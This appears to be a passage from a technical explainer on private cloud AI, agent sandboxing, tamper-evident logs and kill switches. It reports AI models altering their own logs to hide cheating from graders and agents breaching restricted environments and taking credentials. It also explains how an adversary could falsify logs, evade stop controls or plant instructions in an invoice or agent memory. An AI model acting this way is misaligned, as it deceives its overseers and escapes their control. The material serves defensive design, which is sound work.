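The log makes it hard for Apple to secretly run different software on one server, because phones would refuse to use it. Apple promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, so a bad release might run for some time before outsiders could examine it.

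The first version of Google's Private AI Compute relied more on the company's own checks. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the phone verifies that a server can use a certain key, and that Google's internal systems give this key only to servers that have passed attestation. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design strongly protects against a malicious employee, but that Google as an organisation could still decide to expose the data. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and that phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

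Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions against the kind of key theft that TEE.fail demonstrated. Apple keeps a verifiable list of all the hardware in the service, and components that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. A thief would therefore need more than one vendor's key to pass off a fake server as genuine. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported in June that Apple would phase in the full set of protections during beta testing.

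### What the operator can no longer monitor

To keep these promises, the operators give up tools that most cloud services depend on. Apple's servers have no remote command line or general-purpose logging, and they delete a user's data after sending the response. Only predefined measurements and log entries can leave a server. Google also rules out command-line access. When its software handles user data, it keeps only the fixed wording of log messages, so a developer investigating a wrongly blocked answer would find neither the question nor the answer in the logs.

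A safety filter can still run inside the protected environment. Google's service uses one to check each answer against Google's policies before the phone receives it. But abuse monitoring that depends on connecting requests or reading them later is no longer possible.

| Safety task | Ordinary cloud service | Attested private service |
|---|---|---|
| Screen a single request or answer | possible | possible, inside the protected environment |
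| Limit the number of requests per device | possible | possible when issuing anonymous credentials |
| Notice a pattern across one user's requests | possible | not possible from outside |
| Read a suspicious conversation later | possible if the operator kept it | not possible |
| Suspend a user because of what they asked | possible | not possible, because requests carry no identity |

Suppose someone rewords a harmful request until the filter misses it on the 50th try. An ordinary service can notice 49 blocked requests from one account and suspend the account. If a service cannot link the requests, it must judge each one on its own, which gives the person 50 chances to get past the filter. Rate limits slow this down, but anyone who extracts a phone's attestation keys may be able to avoid Google's limits.

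This tradeoff is reasonable for an assistant that summarises private messages. It is harder to justify for a model that can give substantial help with cyberattacks, because its provider would lose the main way to detect misuse spread over many requests. The provider could run a monitor inside the protected environment and let it send out only a narrow alarm. In Apple's design, the monitor would be part of the published software, so users could discover it.

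Google plans to add a memory that lasts between sessions. Help Net Security reports that the keys to it will be only on users' devices and that the server will decrypt the memory temporarily for each request. Google could then build a filter in the protected environment that takes earlier sessions into account. But Anthropic warns that a planted instruction stored in an agent's memory takes effect again each time the agent starts. Google could not search users' stored memories for such instructions because it would not have the keys.

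### Claude Cowork on the desktop

Desktop users usually want protection from the agent but may not be able to tell which actions are dangerous. Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for general office work and does not expect its users to understand command-line instructions. Cowork therefore relies less on permission requests than on fixed limits: a local virtual machine with two mounted folders, and credentials kept on the host.

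In the first version, the virtual machine also contained the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out its tool calls. No program outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions to its limits. In Claude Code, by contrast, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so planted text or a careless click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

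Keeping everything inside the virtual machine made Cowork unreliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and could not explain the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond and help with the repair when the virtual machine doesn't start.

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop from the virtual machine to the host had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is right for an adversary who gets in by running code in the virtual machine. The move even helps, because an adversary who takes over the guest's kernel no longer controls the loop or its record of tool calls. But a flaw in how the loop handles the model's output or a tool's results could now expose the user's account on the host,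 unless something else confines the loop.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to tools on the computer, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there and could break when the virtual machine updated. Some also had to run on the host to reach programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

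Local MCP servers create another way around the folder limits. Suppose a user selects a folder of invoices and has also installed an MCP server for the company's customer database. An attacker could plant an instruction in an invoice to make the agent query the database, and the virtual machine would not prevent it. An administrator should therefore check what each local MCP server can reach, just as they would check a mounted folder.

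A permission prompt can fail to protect the user if the software acts before the user answers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let content from a project folder run code before the user agreed to trust it. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading or running a project's settings.

### A separate safety controller in vehicles and robots

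Stopping the software does not stop a moving car. If the driving computer fails closed and simply sends no more commands, the car keeps rolling, so something else has to bring it to a halt. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture provides a second controller for this purpose. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used Simplex to test complex new controllers and to update controllers on running systems. It has three parts:

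- The complex controller normally drives. It may be a neural network, and it performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety.
- The safe controller is simple enough to verify. It might only be able to brake in a straight line.
- The switch decides which of the two controls the machine.

The switch has to act while the safe controller can still recover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the switch can return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. Nobody has to verify the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting that controller's authority, so that it operates only while the conditions for safe operation hold.

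Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The safe controller can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the car travels another 4 metres. The switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, or every 2 metres. The switch must act once the obstacle is 40 + 4 + 2 = 46 metres away, because waiting for the next check would leave no margin.

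| Distance when the switch acts | Distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 42 m | the car stops 2 m before the obstacle |
| 44 m | 40 m | the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle |
| 42 m | 38 m | the car hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h |

The calculation assumes a steady speed. If the complex controller might be accelerating the car at 2 m/s² until the brakes respond, the limit rises to about 48.5 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking force, a car at steady speed needs 86 metres. A switch that always assumed a wet road would be safe in both conditions but would take control from the complex controller much too early on a dry road.

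*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this problem by working out, as the robot runs, which conditions it can recover from, and choosing among several safe controllers. In simulations and on a physical robot following a path, the system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. It also protected the robot from errors made by a controller trained to imitate examples.

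The switch also needs the correct distance to obstacles. If it detects them with the same neural network as the complex controller, neither will detect an object that the network misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or sensors makes such common-cause failures less likely.

The switch and the safe controller must also keep working if the complex controller's computer crashes or is overloaded, so they need at least freedom from interference. Many industrial robots have a separate safety controller that can cut power to the motors. Some automotive chips include a "safety island", a small group of processors with their own memory and clock. The island still shares a chip with the main processors, so a separate board gives more independence. In either arrangement, the safe controller needs its own connection to the brakes. If its commands pass through the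 main computer, a crash there can disable both controllers.

How quickly a switch must stop a coding agent depends on how easily the agent's action can be undone. If the agent deletes a file, the switch could act afterwards, because the company can restore the file from a backup. But if the agent uploads a deployment key, a switch that acts afterwards is too late, as a DPU's quarantine would be.

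## Keeping logs and stop controls out of the monitored system's reach

If an agent uploads a deployment key before any switch acts, the company has to use the log store to find out what happened and the stop control to halt whatever is still running. This works only if the agent cannot alter either one.

### Logs on the monitored host

If the sandbox's host keeps its own log of connections, an adversary who takes over the host's kernel can delete earlier records, change their times or add connections that never happened. An investigator who later opens the log cannot tell which records are genuine, even among those written before the compromise.

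Signing the records does not help if the signing key is on the same host, because an adversary who controls the host can use the key to sign altered records. It is better to send each record immediately to another server, where the host can add records but not change or delete them. The adversary then cannot alter records sent before the host was compromised, but later ones may be false because the compromised host writes them.

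The log server needs protection too, because an attacker who takes it over or a dishonest administrator could change or delete records. A hash chain can make such changes detectable.

### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, the logging program computes each record's hash from the record and the previous hash: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ). The security processor measures a confidential VM in much the same way while loading it.

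Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which is too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler one. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. Each record is the number of kilobytes that the sandbox uploaded in one minute, and the chain starts from a hash of 100.

| Minute | Uploaded (KB) | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 37 × 100 + 12 = 3,712 | 712 |
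| 2 | 940 | 37 × 712 + 940 = 27,284 | 284 |
| 3 | 8 | 37 × 284 + 8 = 10,516 | 516 |

An adversary changes 940 to 4 to hide the large upload. Anyone who checks the chain now gets 348 for the second minute, but the log still has 284. If the adversary also replaces 284 with 348, the third minute no longer matches, because 37 × 348 + 8 = 12,884 gives 884 and the log has 516.

With the toy function, an adversary could replace the record of 940 KB with a false one of 1,940 KB unnoticed, because both produce the same hash. A real hash function must prevent this, and nobody knows how to find a false record with the same SHA-256 hash as the original.

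### Why the chain needs an outside anchor

The adversary can also replace 516 with 884. All three hashes are then consistent, so the chain passes every check even though the second record is false. A computer can recompute even a chain of millions of records in very little time. A hash chain therefore gives no protection against someone who controls the whole machine that stores it.

An anchor solves this. After the third minute, the log server sends the hash 516 to a place that its administrators cannot change, such as a service run by another organisation. The altered chain ends in 884, so the investigator can see that it does not match the anchored hash. The anchor also exposes a shortened log, because if the adversary deletes the third record, the remaining two still fit together but the chain ends in 284 instead of 516.

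The outside service needs only the latest hash, not the records, so anchoring takes few resources and does not reveal what the agents were doing. If the adversary destroys the records, the hash shows only that something is missing, so a second copy is still needed to find out what it was.

The interval between anchors determines how much an adversary can rewrite. If the company anchors its log once an hour, an adversary who takes over the log server just before the next anchor can change almost an hour of records.

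### Airlock's ledger

Abdollahi and colleagues added an anchored log to Airlock, their design with separate confidential VMs for agent and supervisor. The ledger program runs in the supervisor's virtual machine and keeps four kinds of record:

- each policy that the supervisor loads, with its hash, so an investigator can tell which rules applied to a decision
- each decision about a file request
- each connection that the sandbox opens, with its destination
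- each connection and name lookup that actually leaves the supervisor's virtual machine

Comparing the last two kinds shows whether what left the device matches what the sandbox requested. The ledger saves space by combining all reads and writes of an open file into one record, but it logs each creation, renaming and deletion separately.

The program chains the records with SHA-256 and groups them into windows of two seconds by default. For each window, it computes a Merkle root, a single hash that covers all the window's records, and sends it to Azure Confidential Ledger. This Microsoft service accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Each entry also contains up to 8 KB of the records themselves and counts of any that did not fit. The program writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing has happened. Otherwise, a gap in the ledger could mean either that the agent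 was idle or that the ledger program had stopped.

A new HTTPS connection (the encrypted kind that most websites use) has to wait until the outside service has confirmed the record of that connection. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that nobody can undo a connection once it has left the device. Without the wait, an agent could connect, take over the supervisor and delete the record before it reached the service.

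File accesses do not wait for the service's response, mainly because there are so many of them. The busiest test run made 236,000 file requests. If each had waited in turn for the median response time of 213 milliseconds, the run would have taken about 14 hours longer. Queuing the records instead added 0.16 seconds. Letting file accesses proceed immediately is also less risky, because an agent that has read a secret still needs a way to send it out.

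| Cost of the ledger | Average |
|---|---|
| Wait for each new HTTPS connection | 259 ms |
| New HTTPS connections per task | 14.6 |
| Total wait for connections per task | 3.8 s |
| Time to queue file records per task | 0.07 s |
| Whole task, without and with the ledger | 91.4 s and 95.0 s |

Most of the connections were calls to the model. If the outside service became unreachable, the agent would soon lose access to its model, so this design also adds another point of failure that can stop the agents.

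Unencrypted web requests and name lookups are exceptions and leave without waiting. A name lookup can carry data out, as it did when one of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot in September. The ledger records where and when the agent connected but not what it sent, so uploading source code to an approved site leaves the same kind of record as posting a harmless comment there.

### If the supervisor falls

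An adversary who takes over the supervisor's virtual machine gets its passwords, its policies and the key for writing to the outside service. They can add false entries to that service but cannot change existing ones. If they alter the local records, those records no longer match the anchored roots, and if they delete them, the outside service still has copies of whatever fit within the 8 KB limit.

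The adversary can erase records of the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted requests and name lookups, because these had not yet reached the service. Records of new HTTPS connections are safe because they were sent to the service first.

Everything recorded after the takeover is unreliable. The adversary has the right key, so false entries look valid, and they can keep sending the ten-second signal to make the ledger appear healthy. The ledger doesn't show when the takeover happened, so an investigator has to work that out from other evidence, such as a DPU's traffic counts.

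### Models that altered their own records

OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or change their own outputs or message logs, according to the company's technical report on the July incident. They did this to hide from an automated grader that they had cheated to get an answer. The company found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

According to the same report, none of the observed attempts to falsify the record of tool use changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors received. This suggests that those logs came from a point the models could not reach, which is what a designer should aim for. But this is OpenAI's own finding and covers only the attempts it noticed. An attempt that removed its own traces would be the hardest to notice. OpenAI recognised many of the attempts it did find because the models' reasoning openly described the intent, and an attempt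 without such reasoning would leave less evidence.

### A stop command and a renewable permission

Stopping an agent by sending its host a command works well on one machine but is less reliable on a distributed system, where the command has to cross a network and may get lost or reach a host too overloaded to act on it. If no confirmation comes back, the responder cannot tell whether the command was lost or only the confirmation.

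With renewable permissions, a sandbox stops by default. The control server lets each sandbox run for a short time, for example 30 seconds, and the sandbox may continue only if the server renews its permission. The server can stop an agent by not renewing, so no stop message has to reach the sandbox.

An agent can run unsupervised for up to 36 seconds after a responder decides to stop it. In the worst case, the responder decides just after the server has renewed the agent's permission for another 30 seconds. The clock on the machine that checks the permission may be up to 1 second slow, so the machine lets the agent continue until second 31. Just before that, the agent starts an action that takes 5 seconds.

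longest unsupervised run = permission length + clock error + action in progress = 30 + 1 + 5 = 36 seconds

The last term can easily dominate the total. If the action is a 20-minute build, the total is 30 + 1 + 1,200 = 1,231 seconds. The company therefore needs to either limit how long actions may take or be able to interrupt them. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, the hypervisor can suspend it when the permission expires, which also preserves its memory for the investigation.

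The sandbox must not check its own permission, since an adversary who controls its kernel can set the clock back or skip the check. For the coding assistant, if there is no valid permission, the inference server could refuse to generate outputs and the supervisor could refuse to provide connections or passwords.

A shorter permission stops agents sooner but leaves less time to recover from a network fault. If the server renews permissions every 10 seconds and one renewal message is lost, an agent with a 30-second permission keeps running, while an agent with a 10-second permission stops.

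| What happens | Stop command | Renewable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | the agent stops when the command arrives | the agent stops within 36 seconds |
| The network loses the messages | the agent continues | the agent stops |
| The control server crashes | nobody can stop the agents | all agents stop, wanted or not |

The company can use both, with the command for speed and the permission in case the command fails.

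### When the network divides

If a broken link splits the company's data centre in two, agents that rely on stop commands keep running in the half without the control server, and nobody can stop them remotely. If the agents instead need renewable permissions to run, those cut off from the server stop when their permissions expire, even if they are doing useful work.

To avoid that, the company might put a control server in each half. But then a responder could tell the first server to stop an agent while the second, which has not received the order, keeps renewing the agent's permission.

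Three servers solve this if every renewal and every stop order needs approval from two of them. Any two of the three include at least one that accepted the stop order, and that server blocks later renewals. If the network separates one server from the others, it cannot issue renewals alone, so agents that can reach only that server will stop. However, a responder who can reach only the isolated server cannot stop agents on the other side and needs another route, such as a phone call to someone in the data centre.

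### Copies and jobs elsewhere

Stopping a host stops only what runs on that host. The agent may already have started a job on a rented cloud server, scheduled a task for the next day or created an account that another agent can use. Container management software can also undo a stop, because it normally restarts, possibly on a different host, any container that ended unexpectedly.

This is why OpenAI's shutdown after the July incident took several steps. On 20 July, responders ended six workloads that models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all work with the model family had stopped, and the company had locked down the weights. But on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

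A stop control needs a complete list of what is running. It helps to give each task one identifier and attach it to every resulting job, model call and credential. Withdrawing the identifier then affects them all, wherever they are. The list will not include jobs that the agent has started outside the company's systems with someone else's credentials.

### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

OpenAI's August report includes a plan to respond faster, with a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page the responsible teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

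At the time, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or evaluation task, and a way to end them automatically if nobody responded to the alert. It estimated that the monitoring would require about 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it covers.

Even if everyone met both deadlines, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor first detected it. In July, agents obtained and shared Hugging Face's credentials in less than half an hour.

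The September escape tested the plan. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, well within the goal. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have been stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

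### What OpenAI has put into operation since

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. If the job uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, which asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
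3. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier. Control Room marks the job as terminated and denies its later requests.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as a standard the company is still working towards, so an approved safety case may not yet be as rigorous as one in aviation.

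Model output stops within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the order. The delay exists because the system caches its answers to handle the number of requests. A cached approval works much like a short-lived permission, since the engine can use it until it has to request a new one. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research code is spread over many teams and changes often. With the check there, a job cannot avoid the stop by ignoring it. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's process may keep running without the model, as programs can after a DPU cuts an agent off.

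Control Room fails closed, which protects against failures where it stops responding, but not against an adversary who takes it over and keeps approving jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the fail-closed rule already applied to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI would extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system.

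The system shortens only the last step of the response. In the slowest case that the August plan allows, notification and review take an hour, and the 35 seconds are added to that. In September, much of the delay came from people deciding whether to act, which automatic stops address. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

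| August plan | Reported by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes | monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes |
| Pause if nobody can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | the September run continued for about two and a half hours |
| Stop automatically if nobody answers a page | automatic stop when a model in training reaches the internet |
| Halt evaluations by workload, agent or task | Control Room stops jobs by identifier |

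The last two rows are close but not exact matches. An automatic stop for internet access does not cover every alert that might go unanswered. Responders have to find all the jobs that belong to an evaluation before they can halt all its runs by identifier, though a central register should make those jobs easier to find.

Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. CIOL points out that the company has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.
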